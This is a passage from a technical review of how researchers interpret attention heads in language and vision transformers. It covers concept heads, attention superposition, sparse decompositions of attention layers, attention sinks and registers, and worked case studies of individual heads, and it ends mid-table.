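Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared two kinds of head on a task where this can happen. They gave 17 language models sequences of words or symbols with an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, and asked for the next item, here B. Concept heads are those whose outputs best reflect the pattern, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols, and whether the question is open-ended or multiple choice. Function-vector heads, the "ones that compute" in the paper's subtitle, are those whose outputs most raise the probability of the right answer when copied into a scrambled version of the prompt.

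The researchers removed heads of each kind in order of rank and measured how much more accuracy fell than when they removed the same number of random heads. The average excess loss peaked at 42.6 percentage points for the function-vector heads, with 12.5% of all heads removed, and at 20.7 points for the concept heads, with 19.5% removed.

The heads with the most consistent outputs mattered in all 17 models, but about half as much as the function-vector heads, which were chosen for their effect on the answer. The gap is partly due to that choice, because it was based on this same task. The comparison still shows that ranking heads by what they consistently represent is a poor substitute for ranking them by what they contribute.

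In one of the models, Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues also removed 130 heads that attend to repeated items. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a simple classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the concept heads' outputs.

Attention maps were no better at picking out the heads that matter. In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears only once is also the answer, and the function-vector heads attended to it. A large group that Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads also attended to it, but removing them did less damage on average than removing heads at random.

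## The view that the head is the wrong unit

After finding neurons that respond to unrelated things, many researchers switched from interpreting individual neurons to looking for features, which can involve many neurons at once. Some think the same change is needed for attention heads. The parts of an attention layer that have a single meaning may be smaller than a head or spread over several heads. If so, most heads will look polysemantic however carefully researchers study them.

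Anthropic's researchers call these parts attentional features. Others call them attention units, a term that is harder to confuse with features in the ordinary sense. Luger and colleagues expect a unit to look roughly like a head, with its own rule for where to attend and its own kind of information that it moves.

### Three phrases in two heads

A single head that completes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay". Two heads can avoid this error by taking one phrase each. Two heads are still enough when "keep … under wraps" is added.

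Suppose head 1 attends to "keep" from "in" and "under", while head 2 attends to it from "at" and "under". The numbers show how much each head raises or lowers the score of each possible next word:

| | mind | bay | wraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 writes | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Head 2 writes | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Total after "in" (head 1) | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Total after "at" (head 2) | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Total after "under" (both) | 0 | 0 | +2 |

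The right word always gets the highest score. Neither head promotes "wraps" most strongly, so it scores highest only when both heads act and their other effects cancel. As a side effect, "wraps" also becomes somewhat more likely after "in" and "at". This is attention superposition, in which the layer spreads a behaviour over several heads and each head also carries parts of other behaviours. Someone who studied only head 1 would find that it promotes "mind" and, for no obvious reason, "wraps".

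Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* described this effect in small one-layer transformers trained on token sequences with a few such patterns planted in them. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models encoded each pattern across at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying a head in isolation could therefore be misleading. But *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that, to ensure superposition would occur, they had picked patterns that a single head can't keep apart. The experiment doesn't show how often superposition occurs in ordinary training.

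In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly went further and chose the true units in advance. They invented five, each with its own sparse (mostly zero) attention patterns and OV circuit. The target was the combined output of all five, with negative numbers set to zero, and the model had to reproduce it with two heads. It learned a table of mixing weights, which it used to combine the five attention patterns and the five OV circuits into two of each.

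Write mᵢ for the two mixing weights of unit i, Aᵢ for its attention pattern and Wᵢ for its OV circuit. Multiplying out the two heads gives, before negative numbers are set to zero,

output = Σᵢⱼ (mᵢ·mⱼ) Aᵢ X Wⱼ

Ideally mᵢ·mⱼ would be 1 when i and j are the same unit and 0 otherwise, so that no unit's information travels along another unit's attention pattern. That would take five perpendicular vectors, but a plane can contain only two. The trained model arranged its five vectors in a shape much like those that features form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a regular pentagon, for example, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs, and each of these overlaps causes error. Superposition tended not to appear when the OV circuits were dense, probably because every overlap then disturbed more of the output.

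The toy model's mixing weights and the attention weights of its two heads can be negative, whereas the softmax in real heads never produces a negative weight. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of the toy models so far, including Anthropic's own, captures something that happens in real heads.

### Several roles without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a head can also have several roles without superposition, because it can write along many directions. If it writes about years along one direction and about split words along another, a later layer can read either one from this head alone. A neuron has only one direction, so a neuron with several meanings needs other neurons to tell them apart, which is superposition by definition.

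There is at least one exception among neurons. The 2024 update describes a neuron that fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", with no other neuron active to distinguish the two cases. The model still predicted suitable next tokens for both, using only how strongly the neuron fired. But the model was unusual, because the researchers had pushed it to use very few neurons at a time and removed the path by which information normally bypasses them.

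If a polysemantic head involves no superposition, it is too large a unit, and dividing it would be enough. Luger and colleagues propose trying this on the line-width head. The test would require finding weights for three new heads, one each for years, split words and newlines, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They haven't determined whether this head involves superposition. If it does, other heads may also carry out part of each behaviour, and dividing this one would produce three heads that each hold only part of a behaviour.

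### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, tried to find the units by training a substitute for a whole attention layer. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, receives the same input as the original layer and learns to predict its output. It has far more heads than the original, but each can read only one direction and write only one. At token i, such a unit computes

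zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ·w_V)

and writes zᵢ·w_O. Here xⱼ is the vector of token j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and w_V and w_O are the directions the unit reads and writes. Only the units with the largest z contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of each layer, and 64 of them are active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, with 128 active.

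Because z is a single number, the team could look at the texts that activate each unit most and describe what those texts have in common. One unit in Pythia does induction only for the word "you", and another does it for last names.

For the prompt "36+62=", Llama's substitute layers used three units to fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, add a kind of induction unit that matches characters instead of whole tokens.

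To measure how understandable the units are, the team had GPT-4o describe each one and then use the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other texts. They did the same for features from sparse autoencoders of equal size trained on the attention output. Of 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, and the other 15 were ties. At the 5% level, about one of the 24 would be significant by chance. The team call this parity, which seems fair. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers, either because those layers are more polysemantic or because GPT-4o is worse at following long-range connections.

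The team also traced Pythia's units back to the original heads and counted how many heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit. They report in the main text that about 25% of the units span several heads, but in an appendix the figure is about half, with a quarter spanning two heads and a quarter spanning three or more. The appendix figure is probably the better one, because the appendix gives the full distribution.

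Neither figure measures superposition directly. Under the 90% threshold, a unit that draws 85% of its output from one head counts as spread. Two heads that did the same job would also produce units that span both, even though neither head would contribute to any other job.

### Taking the weights apart

A substitute layer may reproduce the output by a different route from the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this problem by dividing up the model's own weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

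W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. The pieces are trained so that the model needs as few as possible on any one input, and so that the rest can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little change to the model's output. The method tests this with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, as do the key weights, so a single piece can span several heads.

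Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Splitting the query and key matrices into pieces also splits each attention score into contributions, one from each pair of a query piece and a key piece. They could then look for the pairs that make heads attend to the previous token.

In the model's layer 1, head 1 looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token on average. The layer's largest query piece and largest key piece both have their greatest weight in this head, but they also have substantial weight in others, and together they favour recent tokens in several heads. When the team removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Removing only this pair's contribution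 to the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens across these heads.

Previous-token attention involves several heads, and they don't seem to be duplicates. Comparisons of their OV circuits weakly suggest that they read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. Head 1, the head best known for previous-token attention, also attends to punctuation and newlines, combining the same query piece it uses for previous-token attention with a different key piece.

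The method may exaggerate how unified this behaviour is. The two pieces are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so they respond to something that is almost always present. Even if each head had separately learned to use this same signal to favour recent tokens, the method would tend to merge their weights into one piece, because it is designed to keep the number of active pieces low.

A more selective behaviour in the same layer is less spread out across heads. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier, as in "there is". Most of its weight is in one head, with a smaller share in a second and almost none elsewhere.

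### Looking for a confirmed case

Anthropic's attempts to decompose attention led its researchers to believe that real models do use superposition. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes multitoken transcoders, which were trained on an 18-layer model. The method learns 100,000 features, each of which moves its information along its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Because the weights can be negative, some features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single attention map could show.

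When the team restricted each feature to a single head, the model needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between tokens with no apparent relation. In another experiment, the team trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. This autoencoder needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error, which suggests that units can also span layers.

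Redundancy could explain part of both results. If two heads always carried the same information, a method restricted to single heads would need two features where an unrestricted method needs only one. Heads in layers 4 and 10 are especially likely to overlap, since the team picked those layers for having the clearest induction heads. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for why the single-head features were harder to interpret, because a redundant head should be as easy to interpret as the one it duplicates. Jermyn and colleagues treated the single-head comparison as moderate evidence for superposition.

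In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, a team that again included Jermyn, wrote that they still suspected superposition but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. This is compatible with the earlier results, which were averages over many features. The team is looking for one specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. They exclude a known group of heads that jointly determine where to break lines, because each of those heads makes sense on its own.

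By that standard, the previous-token behaviour in Bushnaq's small model wouldn't count as superposition either, since head 1 already shows it clearly. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the behaviour only as distributed, and reserve "superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over.

Induction heads are the best evidence that a head can be a sensible unit. The induction features that Jermyn and colleagues found relied mainly on heads already known for induction. In Pythia-160M, one head contributes more than four times as much to induction as any other. But the Lorsa unit for "you" draws almost equally on that head and another induction head in the same layer.

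Perhaps a behaviour that is useful in nearly every text has a head mostly to itself, while rarer behaviours share heads. If so, the well-known heads are a misleading sample, because researchers noticed them for their clear and frequent behaviour.

### One behaviour in many pieces

Decomposing a layer into smaller units can also go too far. Lorsa, multitoken transcoders and autoencoders on attention outputs all give each unit a single output direction, but an induction head needs many directions because it copies many different tokens. Lorsa therefore has separate induction units for "you", last names, abbreviations and text in Italian, although one rule covers them all. Luger and colleagues think such behaviours might be better understood as a whole. Counting units would make an induction head appear to have hundreds of roles when it may have only one.

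Jermyn and colleagues tried to reassemble the pieces by grouping those that use the same heads in the same proportions. They found clusters with recognisable themes, including induction in computer code. Cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, so there was no natural point at which to stop splitting or merging. They had expected many small clusters for simple associations and a few large ones for copying.

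Where a unit attends is even harder to simplify. Lorsa's performance dropped badly when its query and key vectors had fewer dimensions than the original heads'. To keep the size manageable, the team made each group of 64 units in Pythia share a QK circuit. All the units in a group therefore have the same attention map, and the group is almost an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to build attention patterns from pairs of single directions. Nearly all of their reconstruction came from about a thousand induction features, and it still didn't match the original patterns well. Where some units attend may depend on many directions, and researchers have little experience interpreting such units.

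The substitutes are also incomplete. In one test on Pythia, Lorsa left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, and most of its units were never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing each group of units within the directions that one original head actively uses. This ties each unit to one head, which could make units look less spread out across heads in a later count. Even so, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* already uses Lorsa units to represent attention in graphs of how information flows through Qwen3-1.7B.

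Parameter decomposition is less prone to producing ever narrower pieces as more are allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times their usual number of pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With the comparison methods, which replace the layers between the attention layers, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number allowed.

But a piece still has only one direction in and one out, so a complex behaviour needs many. At least 17 value pieces are associated with attention to punctuation and newlines. To explain why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues had to keep 150 pieces. These 150 weren't the whole explanation, because removing the other pieces in the most damaging way lowered the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

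## Whether a bright region shows where information came from

A bright region in an attention map may contribute almost nothing to the head's output, or may contribute information about a different part of the input, even when the map comes from the right rows and no averaging has distorted it. People who label a head from its attention maps usually assume that it collects information about whatever is visible in the bright region, such as a dog. People who judge heads by their outputs, or who look for units smaller than a head, have reasons to doubt that assumption.

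### Weight times value

A head adds up vectors, and the weights are only one part of the sum. Leaving out constant terms, its output at token i is

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = xⱼ·W_V·W_O

Token j therefore contributes a vector whose length is the weight Aᵢⱼ times the length of f(xⱼ), the transformed value. An attention map shows only the weight. In an invented example, a head attends to three patches of a photograph:

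| Patch | Weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| window | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| dog | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| grass | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The window is by far the brightest patch on the map, but the dog contributes almost three times as much.

The weight on the window still has an effect, because the weights must sum to 1. Without the window, the softmax would raise the other two weights to 0.33 and 0.67, and the contributions of the dog and the grass would rise to 0.67 and 0.33. A large weight on a token with a tiny value therefore reduces what the other tokens contribute to the head's output.

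*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, a language model that reads a whole passage at once. Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model and found that the separator's transformed values were small, and tended to be smallest where the weights were largest (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

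The correction therefore matters most for a few kinds of token. In a typical head, the lengths of the transformed values varied by about 22% around their average, which is too little to reverse a large difference in weight. Common words also had shorter transformed values than rare ones, though they didn't receive less weight.

The team also tested the measure on a task with known answers, matching each English word to its German counterpart in a model that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate averaged over five training runs was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Across all layers, it was 68.5% and 60.4%. Correcting for value size helped, but most layers still gave poor answers.

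Length is also a crude measure. If two patches contribute vectors of length 0.20 in opposite directions, the vectors cancel in the output, yet both patches would be bright on a corrected map. A long vector also may not represent what is visible at its position.

### Tokens that take up surplus weight

BERT's separator token is an attention sink. When a head has no relevant information to gather, it still has to put its attention weight somewhere, and weight on a token with a tiny value vector barely changes the head's output. He and colleagues found signs of such surplus weight when they added built-in sinks to their vision transformers. In the models with sliding windows, 94% to 97% of heads moved more weight to the built-in sink from the background than from objects.

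Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model together with a question. The language model has a text sink, usually the first token of the prompt, and some image tokens behave in much the same way. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied these visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models. The same few background patches were bright whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup". Each of these patches, like the token that marks the start of the text, had extremely large values in one or two particular places in its vector.

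Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, and performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. Using the same measure as Kobayashi and colleagues, they also found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues looked for what turns an image token into a sink in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026). They gave ten vision-language models questions about a small object in a large photograph. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where their share was largest.

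The sinks had similar keys, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key after Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image key. In four models, they created new sinks by giving eight randomly chosen image tokens the text sink's key. Those tokens then received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. A patch can therefore become the brightest one on the map regardless of what it shows.

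They also removed the natural sinks in these four models by editing their keys. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The freed weight went back to the text sink, and the object in question received no more attention than before. Before the edit, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by length.

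Gemma-4 models were an exception. In most of their layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and make up most of the attention output in these layers. Editing these tokens' keys noticeably changed the models' outputs. A bright patch that looks irrelevant is therefore not necessarily inert.

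Sinks can mislead researchers who sort heads by region. A head that attends to a dog and puts its surplus weight on a patch of sky looks polysemantic because its map has two unrelated bright regions. A head that is doing nothing may look monosemantic because its weight is on a single patch. Rank-based scores, such as the AUROC behind the SHS-Index, are less sensitive to sinks. If one of 150 background patches becomes a sink and moves from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the AUROC falls by less than 0.01, but the share of weight on the object may fall sharply.

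### Background patches that describe the whole image

A bright patch of background can also carry a lot of information that has little to do with the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated bright specks in the attention maps of several vision transformers in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In the largest DINOv2 model, the specks belonged to tokens whose final vectors were about ten times as long as the others. About 2% of patches had these long vectors, mostly in uniform areas where neighbouring patches look very similar.

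To find out what these tokens contain, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to make predictions from a single token:

| What the classifier predicted | From an ordinary patch | From a long-vector patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's own position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The model of aircraft in the photograph | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The model of car in the photograph | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| The ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |

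Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image. If the CLS token attends to one of these patches in the sky around an aeroplane, it may be collecting useful information about the aeroplane. Weighting the attention map by value size wouldn't correct it, because the patch's contribution may well be large.

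In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) gave causal evidence that such patches lose their local content. They described how to make the long vectors form at any chosen patches, and used this to protect CLIP from misleading text in images. When they moved the vectors onto the patches containing the text, the share of images on which the text misled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

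### Registers, with and without training

To fix this, Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store this information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. A single register removed the visible specks from DINOv2's maps, and the long vectors disappeared from all three kinds of model they trained with registers. Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

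Cleaner features also helped LOST, a method that locates objects without labels, when the features came from DINOv2. It found an object correctly in 55.4% of the photographs in one test set, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, its score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of this work on more models. The team confirmed that registers clean up the maps of the largest DINOv2 model, but found that bright specks and long vectors don't always occur together. In the next smaller model, some of the brightest patches had vectors of normal length. Several small models also had long-vector tokens, which Darcet and colleagues had found only in the larger versions of DINOv2.

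Models that process an image at several resolutions behaved differently again. In one of them, PVT, the tokens with the longest vectors could be used to predict their own position perfectly, but they were worse than ordinary tokens for predicting what the image showed. Measuring vector lengths therefore won't find every misleading patch, and a long vector doesn't prove that a patch stores information about the whole image.

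Adding registers as Darcet and colleagues did requires retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by finding out what produces the long vectors. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently high activations at the patches with long vectors. They added a blank token to the input, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it, and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The long vector then formed on the added token instead of on an image patch.

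This worked about as well as training. With DINOv2, LOST's score on the same test set rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the score barely changed, although the attention maps outlined objects better. Setting the neurons to zero without providing an extra token lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on what they produce. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly these two models and say that other components may also help create the long vectors.

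Sinks with large attention weights often contribute little, so a large weight can't establish that a token is important. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) nevertheless takes large weights as a sign of importance in vision-language models. It found that long-vector tokens from the vision transformer remain sinks inside the language model, where each received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

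Jiang and colleagues moved the long vectors in a LLaVA model onto an added token and didn't pass that token to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The language model evidently didn't need the stored information for these tasks, though it may have gained from the local detail recovered in the patches.

Registers don't guarantee a clean map. Nozawa and colleagues trained all their main models with registers, but the version trained only on the objective for the area outside the box still had one very bright patch in the top left corner of its averaged maps. The version trained on both objectives didn't have this patch.

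### A head that attends to "a"

Every layer of a transformer moves information between positions. At the input, the vector for a word describes that word and perhaps its place in the text. By the middle of the model, it may also contain much about other words. A later head can then attend to a position because of something an earlier head wrote there, and the later head's map shows only that position, not where the information originally came from.

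Luger and colleagues traced a case of this in Claude Haiku 3.5. The head, in a middle layer, attends mostly between places, people and teams, but its maps were confusing. In one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In another it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known as a Net.

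The second example suggested that the head might attend to things that don't belong together. To check, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say that all five are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

The cause is in the head's weights. Luger and colleagues subtracted each group's average from the query vectors of countries and the key vectors of cities, then compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of foreign cities. In the model's ordinary token vectors, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse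 the relation. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

The remaining word was "a", which has no obvious connection with any country. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and it mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, before the "a". When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, the largest contribution came from the pair made up of an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

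Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced it to 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Attention to "a" was therefore higher with most of these countries than with Zambia, as same-set suppression predicts. But 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original weight.

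Finally, Luger and colleagues investigated how a Zambian feature had reached the word "a". They searched for heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's key weights respond to. A further check would be to remove what the earlier head writes at "a", which should reduce the later head's attention.

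The later head's attention from "Ivory" to "a" fits its behaviour with countries and cities, but the relevant country isn't visible at the attended word. Someone with only the head's map might therefore call the attention noise, or conclude that the head has a second, unrelated role. The head as a whole is still only partly understood. Some of its examples aren't about places, and others show attention between places in the same region. The analysis explains why the head attended to "a" but doesn't establish what it copied from there.

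### What corrected maps recover

Defenders of attention maps can reply that these are reasons to correct the maps, not to discard them. Each correction deals with a different fault:

| Correction | What it fixes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each weight by the length of the transformed value | Bright tokens that contribute little | Contributions that cancel, and information that came from elsewhere |
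| Remove sinks, or move them onto registers | Bright patches that have nothing to do with the object or question | Sinks that the model does use, as in Gemma-4 |
| Trace what earlier heads wrote at the bright position | Information that came from elsewhere | Anything the chosen features or paths leave out |

There is good evidence that removing sinks from attention maps recovers useful information. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps to choose which part of a photograph to enlarge when a model became uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen part missed the object in question 78% of the time using the original map, but only 10% of the time with sinks removed. However, these maps average all the heads in two layers, so the result doesn't validate a label for any single head.

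Kang and colleagues applied the idea to single heads. For each head with at least 0.2 of its weight on the image, they calculated the share of that weight that fell outside the sinks. In their examples, heads with a high share concentrated on the object the text referred to, while heads with a low share had scattered maps. In the high-share heads, moving weight from the sinks to other image tokens slightly improved LLaVA's benchmark scores. Doing the same in every head left the model unable to answer at all, perhaps because many heads rely on the sinks to keep their output small.

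Mixing is the hardest fault to correct. Attention rollout, which Nozawa and colleagues mention among methods for explaining trained models, multiplies the weights of successive layers. Suppose that in the first layer a patch of sky puts 0.8 of its weight on a bird and 0.2 on itself, and that a head in the second layer puts 0.9 of its weight on the sky patch. If each token's vector is half old content and half new, the sky patch is 40% bird after the first layer. The map should then assign 0.36 to the bird and 0.54 to the sky.

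But rollout assumes the even split and ignores the sizes of the values. It also usually averages the heads in each layer, which hides the one head that may have done the copying. Tracing features, as Luger and colleagues did, avoids these problems but takes several steps for each pair of tokens.

### Testing one head

The most direct way to test a particular head is to edit the input and see how the vector contributed by the bright region changes. Suppose a head's maps are bright on a dog in many photographs. A researcher could record the contribution Aᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ) from each dog patch, replace the dog with a cat, and record the contributions again. Keeping the original attention weights for the second run would ensure that any difference came from the values. For comparison, the researcher would leave the dog alone and make an equally large change elsewhere in the photograph.

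If the contribution from the dog patches is large and changes mainly when the dog is edited, the map correctly showed where the information came from. If the contribution is tiny throughout, or hardly changes with either edit, the patches are acting as a sink. If it changes mainly when the rest of the photograph is edited, earlier layers moved the information into the dog patches from elsewhere in the photograph, and the researcher can look for the heads responsible.

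The same test should cover many photographs, because a head may collect local detail in one and place surplus attention weight in another. The test also examines only the head's output, and finding out whether the model relies on that output requires intervening on the head.

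## When several regions or behaviours count as one meaning

Suppose a head attends to a dog and a ball, and its map correctly shows where its information comes from. Someone who sorts regions into categories such as animals and toys will find two and call the head polysemantic. Someone who separates only foreground from background, as the SHS-Index does, will count both as foreground, and so find one category. The same problem arises with behaviours. An induction head follows one rule if we describe it as "copy what came next last time", but hundreds if we list each copied word separately.

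A broad enough description, such as "attends to whatever is useful", would make any head count as monosemantic, so a description has to exclude something. Suppose the photographs contain 20 dogs, 20 balls and 60 other foreground objects, and the head attends to all the dogs and balls and nothing else.

| Description | Attended objects it covers | Ignored objects it wrongly covers |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
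| foreground object | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 |
| dog or ball | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

"Foreground object" is too broad, because it wrongly predicts attention to 60 objects. "Dog or ball" predicts the head's attention without error, but it looks like two meanings joined by "or". Banning "or" wouldn't help much, since "things in a game of fetch" covers both without it. Accuracy can rule out descriptions that are too broad, but it can't determine whether an accurate description names one meaning or two.

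### The answer-selection head

Anthropic researchers found a head that helps a language model answer multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to answer, the head attends to the option the model has marked as correct and copies its label. Luger and colleagues then used HeadVis to see what the head does in ordinary text.

None of the passages with the strongest attention contained a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare, so a model is unlikely to use a whole head for them. The attention maps gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing instead. PCA, which had separated the line-width head's behaviours into clusters, showed one continuous cloud each for the queries, keys and outputs. A single behaviour might produce one cloud, but a PCA plot can miss differences between behaviours.

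Breaking the attention scores and outputs into contributions from features was more informative. In every example, the OV circuit copied content stored at the attended token. The QK circuit varied more across the examples, which included a multiple-choice question, a function for classifying sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. Selecting an answer is one case of this broader behaviour.

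But the examples had no features in common. The query feature for multiple-choice answers, for instance, was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. So the head might have many behaviours that share a template, and "relevant content" might be as loose a description as "foreground object".

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it after the same multiplication. In an invented example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so they are easy to tell apart. But if a head's key weights add the two numbers, both features become 1, and every query gives them the same score. The head then can't distinguish them, although other parts of the model can.

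Similarly, in the real head, the features closest to "correct answer" marked relevant content in other contexts as well as in multiple-choice questions. These features were nearly perpendicular in the model's ordinary token vectors, but the key weights brought them close together. The query weights did the same on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to one about years were also about years.

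Some closeness could arise by chance, because the key weights compress long vectors into shorter ones and HeadVis draws on ten million features. But chance wouldn't favour features with a common theme. A head also gains little by separating features that never occur in the same text. A prompt containing both a multiple-choice question and a sentiment function would be a useful further test of whether the head follows one rule. If it does, it should sometimes attend to the sentiment label when the model is about to choose an answer.

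Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they "aren't fully convinced". They examined only a handful of examples, and they have no description precise enough to be proved wrong. They could check every passage against such a description, or have another model do so, but for now a new example only has to resemble a loose template. A short description may not exist even if the head does one thing, because its behaviour may depend on many directions at once.

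### A general "context" head

Head 5.10 of GPT-2 Small raises the same problem. Its annotator called it polysemantic because its top features cover some unrelated topics, but it could count as a monosemantic "context" head under a broader description.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a context feature that is active in texts about pets. The head that contributes most to this feature attends to earlier words such as "dog" and "veterinary" and moves information from them. When the feature was strongly active, these words explained over 90% of the variation in the head's contribution.

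Head 5.10 could use one rule for every topic, "gather earlier words that reveal the topic", or it could have a separate way of finding the relevant words for each topic. Which one it does can't be told from its output features, but comparing how its key weights treat words from different topics might show it.

A third head is harder to describe as having one role. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines a head that mainly predicts the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "17" after "16". The head also helps with acronyms and with predicting a number greater than an earlier one. "Move forward in an order" could cover both successors and greater numbers, but not acronyms. *Successor Heads* therefore relies on successors and acronyms when it calls the head's behaviour the cleanest example of polysemantic behaviour found in a large language model up to then.

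### Shared words that look like unrelated topics

A head may be active at "bank" both in an article about loans and in a description of a river. The head may simply respond to the word, even though a reader who lists the topics will find two.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much such cases affect evidence for superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. They chose 407 words with at least two distinct senses, from a collection of text in which people had labelled each word's sense. They then compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

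| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
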